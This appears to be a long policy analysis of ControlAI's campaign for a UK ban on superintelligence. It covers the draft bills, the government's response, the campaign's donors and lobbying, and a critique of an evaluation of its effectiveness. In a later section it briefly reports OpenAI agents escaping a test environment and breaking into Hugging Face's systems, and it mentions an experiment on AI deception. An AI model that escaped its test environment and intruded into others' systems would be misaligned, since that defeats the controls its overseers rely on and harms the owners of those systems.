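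Unlike ControlAI's British draft, the American bill would pause the development of the most advanced AI, including systems far short of superintelligence, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's approval to deploy an advanced system. If the pause applies only to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold for the training licence in ControlAI's UK brief, it would miss the same efficient models.

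The two proposals also define superintelligence differently. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives the American definition as AI that either exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The first condition covers an obedient superhuman system without any argument over the word "can", but applying it requires a measure of general intelligence, which the British draft does not need.

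| System | Superintelligence under ControlAI's draft? | Superintelligence under the American bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking model that can disable the police and army | Probably | Only if it could overthrow the government or disempower humanity |
| Contained system that improves itself | Unclear, but the ban on automated research applies | Depends on its abilities |
| Superhuman system that obeys its owner | Almost certainly | Yes |

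In MeriTalk's version, which cites a summary of the bill, the ban covers AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best chatbots already match people on many written tests, so a court could decide that this wording bans products now on sale. Casar says the bill also targets AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input, but he was describing the bill's purpose, not quoting an offence.

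The penalties are severe in both countries. In the US, an offender could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a company under what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". Some employees of AI companies publicly support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

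Sanders and Casar are little more likely to succeed than Sobel. Republicans control Congress, and Donald Trump told the UN the day before the launch that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He had just ordered his officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, so he may have been talking about AI in general. Either way, he is very unlikely to sign the bill, and the worldwide ban that Sobel wants could not work without the US.

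### The letter to Andy Burnham

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in support of Sobel's bill, in a letter published by ControlAI. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing". Fifteen former ministers signed, as did Lord Butler, who once ran the civil service. Other signatories included John McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others.

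The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the milder campaign statement, which more than 125 lawmakers had signed. A simple comparison gives 70 ÷ 125 = 56%, but the 125 include members of the devolved legislatures, while the letter came from MPs and peers. In May the statement had 93 signatories at Westminster. If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, then about

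70 ÷ 93 ≈ 75%

of those supporters were willing to go further. The true share is lower if the letter attracted new people. Even so, it suggests that many signatories were readier to accept a prohibition than their cautious statement implied.

It is less certain how firmly the supporters hold that view. Everyone expected the bill to fail, so they did not have to weigh its costs as they would before a real vote. Their support also does not show that they had read ControlAI's draft, which included life sentences for automated research. They made up only about 5% of MPs and peers, and the peers among them could not help the bill pass the Commons.

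*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day of Sobel's speech, before the letter arrived, that ministers would not support the bill but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. After the letter, the government repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

Ministers have not published a detailed case against the bill. The Cabinet Office gave their general position on 9 September, in response to warnings from researchers at Anthropic. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a spokesperson said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone", and that Britain would keep testing the most advanced models and base its policy on evidence. The need for other countries to act is a fair objection to a purely domestic law, but a weaker one to Sobel's bill, which would oblige ministers to seek an international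 ban. A stronger objection is that Britain would lose researchers and investment at once, while an agreement might never come.

The government's alternative relies on testing that companies can refuse, and this weakness was also visible that week. LBC reports that Burnham was answering questions in the Commons about a Financial Times story that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. This is an argument for making the tests compulsory, as Labour's manifesto promise would allow, and one can accept it without supporting a ban.

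Some politicians who share Sobel's alarm want a different law. Darren Jones, a Labour MP and former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the UN secretary-general in the same week to ask for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". Jones would let companies build it under international rules, whereas Sobel would ban them from building it.

By the end of November Burnham was describing the danger much more strongly. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI had written to him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, although this remained "highly uncertain". AISI also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping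 point, which 10 Downing Street said was AI that improves itself without human direction. ControlAI's draft bill would make developing such AI a crime. Burnham's proposal for the G20, the "Manchester Compact", would let a company build a superintelligence if it could prove it had control.

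## Money, staff and the contrast with a research organisation

With a staff of about 15 at most, ControlAI has commissioned polls, worked with YouTube creators, drafted a bill and briefed lawmakers in four countries. It depends on donations but says little publicly about who gives them or how much they give.

### The search for donors

The Guardian named one backer, Jaan Tallinn, when it covered the campaign in December 2025, but gave no amount or date. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, is one of the largest donors to AI safety. He was also an early investor in Anthropic. A worldwide ban would stop Anthropic from pursuing its main aim, so he would probably lose money if ControlAI succeeded.

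Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes the grants it recommends. ControlAI does not appear in any round from 2021 to 2026. Tallinn evidently does not object to funding this kind of campaign, since the 2026 round recommended $1,017,000 from him for PauseAI Global, plus $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Guardian may still be right, because Tallinn can give directly or through another organisation, and the fund warns that its latest recommendations may be missing from the list.

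The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains how Tallinn chose that year's recipients. Twelve evaluators, nine of whom agreed to be named, estimated how useful further money would be to each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts, which totalled $34.33 million. Two of the evaluators, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, work at MIRI and want much the same ban as ControlAI. They would have been sympathetic to an application from ControlAI, so it is more likely that ControlAI did not apply than that it was turned down.

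The Future of Life Institute (FLI), ControlAI's close ally, would be another natural donor. FLI's *2025 Grants* describes eight projects, including a fellowship for European policy careers and a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project, but none of ControlAI's. FLI presents these as only some of its grants for the year, so it could have funded ControlAI without listing it.

ControlAI's own publications add little financial detail. In his excerpts from *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), Miotti calls the budget small "compared to the scale of the problem" and gives an email address for potential donors. He does not state the organisation's income or spending, or name its donors.

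Forethought, a non-profit that studies subjects such as AI-enabled coups, tells donors much more than ControlAI does. Its *2025 Fundraiser* said it could cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. It asked for $3.9 million to expand and keep going until June 2027, and gave $2.4 million as a more basic request. A donor considering a gift of $100,000 could see roughly what the money would change. ControlAI could publish the same kinds of figures without naming its donors.

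### Staff time and the cost of a signature

ControlAI had between nine and 15 full-time employees over 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom focused on UK lawmakers, according to lgonza and a co-author. Miotti gave the total as fewer than 15 in March 2026, the latest published figure. ControlAI also had one person in Canada, one in Germany and, by April, two in the United States, one of whom had just joined. In total, about seven people briefed lawmakers. The other seven or eight ran the organisation, wrote its policies, dealt with journalists and creators, and maintained the email tool.

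Without a published budget, nobody outside the group can calculate what a signature cost in pounds. The staff figures do allow an estimate in working time. Three people over the 16 months to May 2026 make four staff-years. At about 220 working days a year, this comes to

4 × 220 ÷ 125 ≈ 7 working days per signature.

The estimates below convert this into money, assuming that each employee costs between £60,000 and £100,000 a year, including tax and office space. The lower estimate counts only the three people who worked on UK lawmakers, while the higher one counts the whole organisation, assuming an average of 12 employees.

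| Staff counted | Staff-years | Assumed total cost | Cost per signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK lawmaker team | 4 | £240,000–£400,000 | £1,900–£3,200 |
| All employees | 16 | £960,000–£1.6 million | £7,700–£12,800 |

The lower estimate leaves out the cost of managers, polls and videos, which may have helped the team. The higher one includes work in Washington, Ottawa and Berlin. Neither includes fees to creators or pollsters. If the count starts in September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began, both rise by a quarter. Each British signature therefore probably cost a few thousand pounds, which is a small sum in national politics, though a signature only adds a name to a mild statement.

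### The plan for $50 million a year

The same kind of guess, at $100,000 to $200,000 per employee, puts ControlAI's staff costs between $900,000 and $3 million a year. In April 2026 Miotti and colleagues asked for $50 million a year, almost 50% more than the total Tallinn's 2025 round recommended for AI safety and his other causes.

ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief members of Congress and about six to brief state legislators. It would more than triple its British effort and set up a team like the present British one in each of the other G7 countries and the EU. For roughly another $5 million, it could put at least one person in many other countries, including almost all of the G20.

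Advertising would probably cost more than the American briefings. Miotti and colleagues want about two billion ad impressions, because they think people have to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. Online adverts often cost about $5 to $10 per thousand impressions, so two billion would cost $10 million to $20 million. Even at $300,000 each, the 24 American advocates would cost only $7.2 million. With this budget, ControlAI would run a mass advertising campaign as well as briefings.

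They write that 18 advocates would have the capacity to meet every member of Congress within three to six months. Their own results suggest it would take longer. In the five months before April, about one employee met 18 members, or 3.6 a month. At that rate

535 members ÷ (18 advocates × 3.6 a month) ≈ 8 months.

lgonza and their co-author report the same 18 members, but over about nine months and with 1.2 full-time staff, which makes the estimate worse. At that rate, the 18 advocates would need almost a year and a half. The first 18 members were also presumably among the easiest to meet. Miotti answers in the comments on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* that new employees should do at least as well as the first ones, because they start with a tested script and can point to existing supporters. The signing rate in Britain rose over time, which gives his answer some support.

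The appeal puts the chance of success at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. A footnote attributes these figures mostly to "gut feeling". One author explained in the comments that two of them had guessed separately and arrived at similar figures. He had first listed the main barriers to a ban and estimated the chance of overcoming each, but stopped because every barrier he added lowered the total. Five barriers with a 63% chance each give 0.63^5 ≈ 10%, while eight give about 2.5%. His worry was reasonable, but the example also shows how much the result depends on the number of barriers counted. A footnote lists the barriers the authors considered, and they invited readers to make their own estimates.

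A reader asked for any record of forecasting, such as past annual reports in which ControlAI had accurately predicted its costs and results. Others replied that people on LessWrong often put numbers on their intuitions. That is true, but those people are not usually using the numbers to ask for $50 million. ControlAI changed the post's title, in which it had promised a 10% chance. Publishing budgets and targets for each year would meet the reader's request better, because donors could compare them with actual spending and results.

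### A campaign, a company and a research group

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does technical research on AI safety, is a useful comparison. Tallinn's 2025 round recommended $919,000 for it, of which $719,000 was a matching pledge, payable only if other donors gave too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the group's main supporters, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. As an American charity, FAR.AI must make its annual tax return public.

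Conjecture, where Miotti worked before, raised money from investors.

| | ControlAI | Conjecture | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Briefings, draft laws, polls and public campaigns | Alignment research, then systems that people could audit | Experiments and papers |
| Measure of success | Signatures, public declarations and, eventually, a ban | Technology that works and earns money | Findings that other researchers confirm and use |
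| Source of money | Donors, mostly unnamed | Investors | Foundations and funds, which it names |
| Hiring | Often people new to policy, whom it trains | Researchers and engineers | Researchers, with a plan to grow from 15 to more than 30 |
| Time to a result | Days or months for a signature, years for a ban | Announced its closure after four years | Months or years for a paper |
| How errors come to light | Lawmakers object or stop replying | The technology fails or nobody buys it | Other people repeat the experiment |
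| What a funder can verify | Names, speeches and amendments, but not what caused them | Accounts and working technology | Tax returns, methods and results |

How errors come to light matters most. In 2022 researchers from FAR.AI and several universities announced that they had trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. Go players objected that it won on a technicality, tricking KataGo into ending the game early under scoring rules meant for computers. The researchers then trained a second attack that won by capturing large groups of stones. A FAR.AI researcher who was a strong amateur player learned the method and beat KataGo himself with almost no help from a computer. The critics had found a real weakness in the first result, and anyone who doubted the second could test it on their own computer.

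ControlAI finds some of its mistakes quickly too. If an email gets no replies, the staff rewrite it, and a lawmaker who thinks an explanation is too long may say so. Miotti and colleagues believe there is "no danger" of an employee fooling themselves about progress, because they count signatures and public declarations. This is right about the signatures, since a name is either on the list or not, but the count doesn't measure whether what the staff tell lawmakers is true. A briefing that exaggerates a danger may win more signatures than an accurate one, whereas an experiment that rests on a false assumption tends to fail when somebody repeats it.

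Donors can check many of ControlAI's results. It publishes supporters' names, and Hansard records speeches in which peers thank the group. It is harder to check how much of this would have happened without the campaign, how many lawmakers ignored the emails, or what benefit a signature brings. Donors to FAR.AI have a similar difficulty. They can verify its research more easily than the benefit, because an excellent paper about Go may do nothing to make powerful AI safer.

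Conjecture's investors had the simplest test, which was whether the company eventually made money. But a company can make money with a product that does nothing for safety, or do useful research and still fail commercially. A non-profit doesn't have to sell anything, so it can ask for a ban that no investor in AI would want to fund. But it also doesn't get the feedback that a company gets when customers stop buying.

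One reader of the appeal asked what ControlAI would do if it won, since non-profits often find a new cause instead of closing. The reply mentioned a long holiday for the staff, then the institutions people would need to live with very powerful AI, which would exist even under a ban, so ControlAI would clearly have more work. FAR.AI has a similar interest in finding new weaknesses, but others can test its claims to have found them.

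### Rules on charities and lobbying

In England, a charity may campaign for a new law if that serves a charitable purpose, so a cancer charity can press for a smoking ban. But a body that exists to change the law cannot be a charity. The High Court applied this rule in the early 1980s to a trust that Amnesty International had set up, because the trust's aims included changing the laws of other countries.

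ControlAI could argue that its purpose is to save lives and that a ban is only the means. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, would probably reject this, because it does not let political campaigning become a charity's sole continuing activity, and nearly everything ControlAI does serves the campaign for a ban. ControlAI describes itself as a non-profit, not a charity. It offers its own bill to any parliamentarian who wants to table it, which it may do freely as an ordinary company limited by guarantee. However, it cannot use Gift Aid, the tax relief that turns a £100 gift to a charity into £125.

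The company has to file annual accounts at Companies House, the public register of companies. A small company can leave its income and spending out of the published version, so even up-to-date accounts might show only what ControlAI owns and owes. The company would not have to name its donors in them.

British lobbying law requires even less. The statutory register covers consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. As lgonza and their co-author point out, ControlAI lobbies directly and has no consultants in the register, while 12 AI organisations do, including Meta, which has three firms. The register leaves out companies' own lobbyists as well as ControlAI's staff, and it doesn't cover meetings with backbenchers, where ControlAI does most of its work. Departments separately publish ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but they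 need not disclose a briefing for a Prime Minister's adviser.

Canada asks lobbyists to report their meetings with federal politicians every month. Miotti and colleagues claim that ControlAI's one Canadian employee held more such meetings in February 2026 than any other lobbyist or advocate. Readers can check this against the Canadian register, but they have no similar way to check ControlAI's claim that it has briefed 150 parliamentarians in Britain.

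British election law requires groups to register with the Electoral Commission if, in the year before a general election, they spend more than £10,000 on campaigning that could reasonably seem intended to influence how people vote. Briefing MPs does not count, but ControlAI might have to register if it spent that much on urging voters to choose candidates who had signed its statement.

The American rules depend mainly on an organisation's tax status. Most charities are 501(c)(3) organisations, whose donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income. They may not support candidates, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of their work. Many choose a formula that sets the limit as a share of their spending. They may spend 20% of the first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity reaches that maximum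 with a budget of $17 million:

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + 5% × $15.5 million = $1 million.

Under this formula, a charity with the $50 million that ControlAI wants could spend only 2% of it on lobbying. Research and much general public education would not count towards the limit, but asking members of Congress to support a ban would. ControlAI's American arm is instead a 501(c)(4), which can lobby without a financial limit as long as the lobbying serves its public purpose. It may also support candidates if this is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, so a gift costs a wealthy American considerably more than the same gift to FAR.AI.

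Some groups use both forms. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, is a charity, and its Action Fund does political work. The 2024 round of Tallinn's grants included separate recommendations of $1,146,000 for the charity and $1,621,000 for the Action Fund. ControlAI has not described having a charity of its own. This is simpler, but it means that any research ControlAI does comes from the same organisation as its lobbying.

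A 501(c)(4) must make its tax return public, including its total income, spending and leaders' pay. If ControlAI's American arm uses the calendar year, its 2025 return was due by mid-November 2026. An organisation with its own lobbyists must also register with Congress once it spends more than about $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and then report that spending every quarter. One full-time employee who briefs Congress would normally cost more than that, so the rule almost certainly applies to ControlAI. Neither the tax return nor the lobbying reports have to name donors.

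Germany has stricter disclosure rules. Since 2024, organisations in the Bundestag's lobby register have generally had to name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their donations in a year. ControlAI registered there from its Washington address, so a dominant donor to its American arm should appear by name in the register, although British law would let the same donor stay anonymous.

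### Technical knowledge and campaigning

People who have built AI systems can tell lawmakers things that companies may prefer to leave out. Miotti and colleagues give the example of Sam Altman, who once said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. When a US senator asked whether he had been thinking of jobs, Altman talked about employment and did not correct him. They add that lawmakers find it odd when an expert signs one statement about extinction and then says nothing more. If researchers who expect a catastrophe stay silent to look neutral, lawmakers get a misleading picture of their views.

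Technical knowledge also improves a proposal. ControlAI's draft bill restricts AI systems that do AI research, a provision that someone who thought of AI only as a chatbot would probably have missed. But having worked near an AI laboratory doesn't guarantee careful drafting. The earlier UK brief limited computing speed without specifying the type of arithmetic, an omission that an engineer should have caught.

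Leahy helped to build large language models, but Miotti's job at Conjecture was strategy and governance. Miotti says the group's work with lawmakers began with people who had no political contacts and between zero and a few years' experience in policy. ControlAI regards this as an advantage because it can train more such people. But it also means a backbencher usually hears experts' views from a trained advocate, who may not be able to say how another expert would answer.

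Advocates also choose their evidence. ControlAI talks only about extinction from superintelligence, because it thinks vaguer fears lead to weak laws. A researcher who found that a control method worked better than expected would publish the result, but ControlAI's staff would have little reason to put it in a briefing. Miotti and colleagues write that not building superintelligence is the only way to avoid extinction that experts can truly form a consensus on. This is their judgement of what experts could agree on, but it reads as if experts already agree. Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, for example, hold differing views.

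Research groups are not neutral either. FAR.AI receives money from a fund that AI companies support, and it would find it harder to get grants if people stopped worrying about AI. But it can publish a reassuring result without abandoning its purpose, whereas such a result would require ControlAI to reconsider the campaign it exists to run. FAR.AI therefore deserves more trust about what models can do. Researchers have no special authority on how Parliament should respond, and ControlAI is at least open about wanting a particular law.

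The campaign and the research it cites are also less separate than they look to a lawmaker. ControlAI's briefings begin with the Center for AI Safety's statement and often include Apollo Research's experiment on deception. In 2023 and 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than $3 million from Tallinn for the Center for AI Safety, excluding the Action Fund, and $894,000 for Apollo. If the Guardian is right, the same donor has supported the campaign and the organisations behind two of its main pieces of evidence. This does not make the evidence false. Geoffrey Hinton did not need Tallinn's money to sign the statement, and other researchers can repeat Apollo's experiment. But an MP who hears a campaigner, a research group and a safety centre agree may think they are independent of one another. ControlAI could correct that impression by explaining at the start of a briefing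 who funds each.

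## How much the campaign changed

The most detailed evaluation of ControlAI comes from people who work with it. lgonza and a co-author published it on the EA Forum in May 2026, as the first of a planned series. They acknowledge that their ties to ControlAI are an "obvious potential conflict of interest". They belong to Torchbearer Community, which says it and ControlAI together sent 140,000 messages to lawmakers, so they are partly evaluating a campaign their own group helped run. But they published the numbers behind their conclusions, so readers can redo the calculations.

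### The comparison with eight campaigns

The study compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen to represent different methods, sizes and political circumstances. It records how many supporters each campaign won, how long that took and, where possible, how many staff worked on Parliament. It also rates how much each campaign asked of its supporters and how new its subject was, and notes whether the campaign began with any of six advantages, such as founders who knew MPs, celebrity supporters or an established organisation behind it.

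| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Study's rating of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | High |
| Zero Hour (2020), for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | High |
| People's Pledge (2011), for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | Moderate |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005), for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Moderate to high |
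| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | 80, after a peak of over 130 | 15 years | 3–5 | Low |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022), against climate policies | About 50 | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informally | Medium |
| Results UK (1986), for international development | Over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | Low |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge (2025) | 1,152 councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 | High |
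| Greenpeace's Climate Vote (2023) | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown | Very low |

The authors conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate among the campaigns they compared, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. They think funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective things that people who take extinction from AI seriously can do.

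Five of the eight campaigns are little help in judging ControlAI's speed. Greenpeace collected promises from voters. Results UK counts the members of parliamentary groups it has supported over four decades, and the Conservative Environment Network asks MPs only to affiliate. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group consists of MPs who organised themselves. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors. It recruited 6.8% of all councillors in two months, while ControlAI took 16 months to recruit a similar share of parliamentarians. According to the paper, national politicians are harder to recruit, and the Palestinian campaign had 40 years of activism behind it and a war in the news.

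The authors deserve credit for choosing well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which made the test harder for ControlAI. They write that the People's Pledge had substantially greater resources, but their own figures give it four to six staff in total, against nine to 15 for ControlAI. The People's Pledge may well have had more money, since its chairman was the wealthy Labour donor John Mills, and it certainly had more famous supporters, including Boris Johnson, who signed within ten days of its launch.

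### The rate for MPs alone

ControlAI's 125 supporters in 16 months come to about 94 a year. Zero Hour, a small group that is probably its closest counterpart, won 246 in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI therefore looks twice as fast. But its total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and about half of its 93 signatories at Westminster are peers. Nearly four-fifths of Zero Hour's supporters are MPs, and the People's Pledge counted nobody else. MPs matter most to a campaign for a new law, because the Commons can usually overrule the Lords. For MPs alone, the calculation is:

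ControlAI: 46.5 × 12 ÷ 16 ≈ 35 a year

Zero Hour: 192 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 35 a year

| Campaign | All supporters per year | MPs per year | MPs per year for each member of staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | 35 | 12 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI's rate for MPs is therefore the same as Zero Hour's, and the People's Pledge was about two and a half times as fast. If anything, the figure of 35 is too high. Using the 44 MPs on ControlAI's public list would lower it to 33, and counting from September 2024 instead of December would lower it to 28.

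The claim that ControlAI uses its staff unusually well has weaker support. Counting all signatories, ControlAI recruited about 31 a year for each member of its parliamentary team. Zero Hour recruited between 22 and 45, depending on whether one or two of its staff worked on Parliament, so it is unclear which group was more efficient. Counting only MPs, Zero Hour and the People's Pledge both recruited more per staff member each year than ControlAI, even at the bottom of their ranges.

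ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from peers and devolved members. It recruited about 35 peers a year, while Zero Hour recruited about ten. Those peers held the two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. The Lords can also defeat the government on an amendment, but peers cannot carry a bill through the Commons.

Averages over such different periods are only a rough guide. Campaigns tend to slow down once they have recruited the most sympathetic members, as ControlAI's did in 2026, so Zero Hour may have recruited more than 35 a year at the start. Zero Hour's five and a half years also include a general election that replaced about half of the Commons, while ControlAI's supporters there have not yet faced one. An election can undo years of recruiting, as in 2024, when the Conservative Environment Network's support among MPs fell from more than 130 to 49.

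### Whether the new subject makes up for it

The EA Forum study also argues that ControlAI had a harder task than the other campaigns, each of which had at least one of the six advantages, while ControlAI had none. Zero Hour, for example, began after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act, adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI started, almost no legislator anywhere had publicly put their name to a warning about extinction from AI, and its staff had no contacts in Parliament.

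ControlAI had more advantages than this suggests. The study credits the People's Pledge with favourable public opinion because, before it launched, 61% of the public wanted a referendum. In ControlAI's own poll of October 2023, more than a year before the first emails to parliamentarians, 60% supported a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. The 61% surely held their view more firmly, since the British had argued about Europe for decades. ControlAI could also point to Labour's manifesto and to the 2023 statement on extinction, which the heads of the leading AI companies had signed.

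Other campaigners later made the subject more respectable. Stephen Fry, Richard Branson and five Nobel laureates were among those who signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 letter, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.) ControlAI passed 100 supporters about seven weeks after the letter.

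MPs can also find it easier to sign a statement on a new subject. In 2025 no large party had a settled position on superintelligence, so an MP who signed was unlikely to anger her party's managers. The People's Pledge worked on an issue that bitterly divided the Conservatives. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions and voted for a referendum. Nobody has yet asked ControlAI's supporters to do anything comparable. The study still rates ControlAI's request as high and the People's Pledge's as moderate, even though ControlAI was asking Labour MPs to support something in their own manifesto.

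The first 20 or so signatures are impressive because the subject was new, so those lawmakers risked looking foolish and could point to few colleagues who had already signed. But novelty doesn't show that the campaign was exceptionally fast, since nobody knows how many fewer MPs a year a campaign signs up when its subject is new. Thirty-five a year is a good result for three people with an alarming and unfamiliar message, though it is also a fairly ordinary pace for a successful British campaign.

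The authors give the strength of the opposition as another reason to be impressed. They found at least 530 ministerial meetings for the AI industry and about one for ControlAI. Most of the industry's meetings were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy. Industry had 314 meetings there, or about five a week, and ControlAI had none. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind alone had 37, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 in total. The authors point out that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because companies lobby ministers and ControlAI briefs backbenchers. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of how hard the signatures were to get, and better evidence of whether ControlAI could have influenced the government.

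### What Burnham announced

The government's language changed sharply on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, based on his four guardrails of human intervention, disclosure, independent checks and AI that serves the public. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

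He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street, AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and will offer its expertise to other countries. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI and protecting public services from cyberattacks.

ControlAI has wanted a prime minister to talk like this since 2023, but Burnham's proposals are far from what it asks for. He wants people to be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, whereas ControlAI expects intervention to fail once superintelligence exists, so it wants nobody to build it. ControlAI's draft bill would also ban AI that improves itself without human direction, which Burnham did not propose. The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in Downing Street's account of what he said.

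Burnham did not meet the much milder request in the campaign statement either. More than 125 lawmakers had asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. The closest thing to binding regulation is a clause that ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October, which would reportedly let them inspect AI companies and test their systems. The clause would give the government information about dangerous models but would not set any limits on them.

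The Manchester Compact would not necessarily slow the path to superintelligence, and Miotti had already rejected this kind of compromise. He wrote in September, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, that merely slowing the path would do nothing to reduce the danger of extinction.

The compact may also become weaker before anyone signs it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on an analysis by Politico, describes internal disagreements, a very tight timetable and the difficulty of satisfying the United States, China and the technology companies at once. The G20 works by consensus, and Donald Trump has said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Associated Press (2026) puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's own.

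### Other explanations for the change

Burnham was Mayor of Greater Manchester when ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians, and he became Prime Minister in July 2026. AI seemed largely peripheral to him at first, according to the Financial Times, as cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. ControlAI had reached 125 signatures two months before he took office, but his concern grew during a five-month run of events that would have alarmed any prime minister. This suggests that the signatures alone did not persuade him.

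The run of events began in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was close to what ControlAI had been telling lawmakers to expect, and they could understand it without a briefing. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reports that even Trump raised the possibility of further controls. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for tools that could give people more time to deal with the risks. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) also connects the British and American bills to fears of AI systems escaping human control.

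In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti, who leads ControlAI, writes that this alerted lawmakers around the world to the danger, and that over 70 British parliamentarians signed a public letter asking Burnham for a ban three days later. Miotti therefore gives Coxon much of the credit for ControlAI's best moment of the year. But the resignation cannot explain Sobel's bill, because ControlAI had a draft online by May. It cannot fully explain the letter either, because collecting 70 names in three days would be very hard without a draft bill to endorse, an MP to sponsor it and a list of lawmakers who had already heard the argument. ControlAI's share of the credit for the letter seems large, since two years of briefings meant that people in Parliament were ready to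 act when Coxon made the issue urgent.

The best evidence that the letter influenced Burnham is its timing. On 11 September the signatories asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. Eleven days later, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he would do so, with Britain as an "honest broker". Neither the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) nor AISI's letter can have caused that decision, because both came two months later. But Darren Jones had also asked Burnham for a treaty, in the week of the bill, and the heads of several AI companies had just called for a slower pace. If Burnham wanted an international agreement, he would probably have thought of the G20 anyway, since he was about to chair it.

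The main change in November was greater urgency. A cyberattack forced some of the DWP's services offline, and Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. An attack on the department that pays pensions and benefits is a much more familiar problem for a government than the risk of extinction, and its response is much harder to delay.

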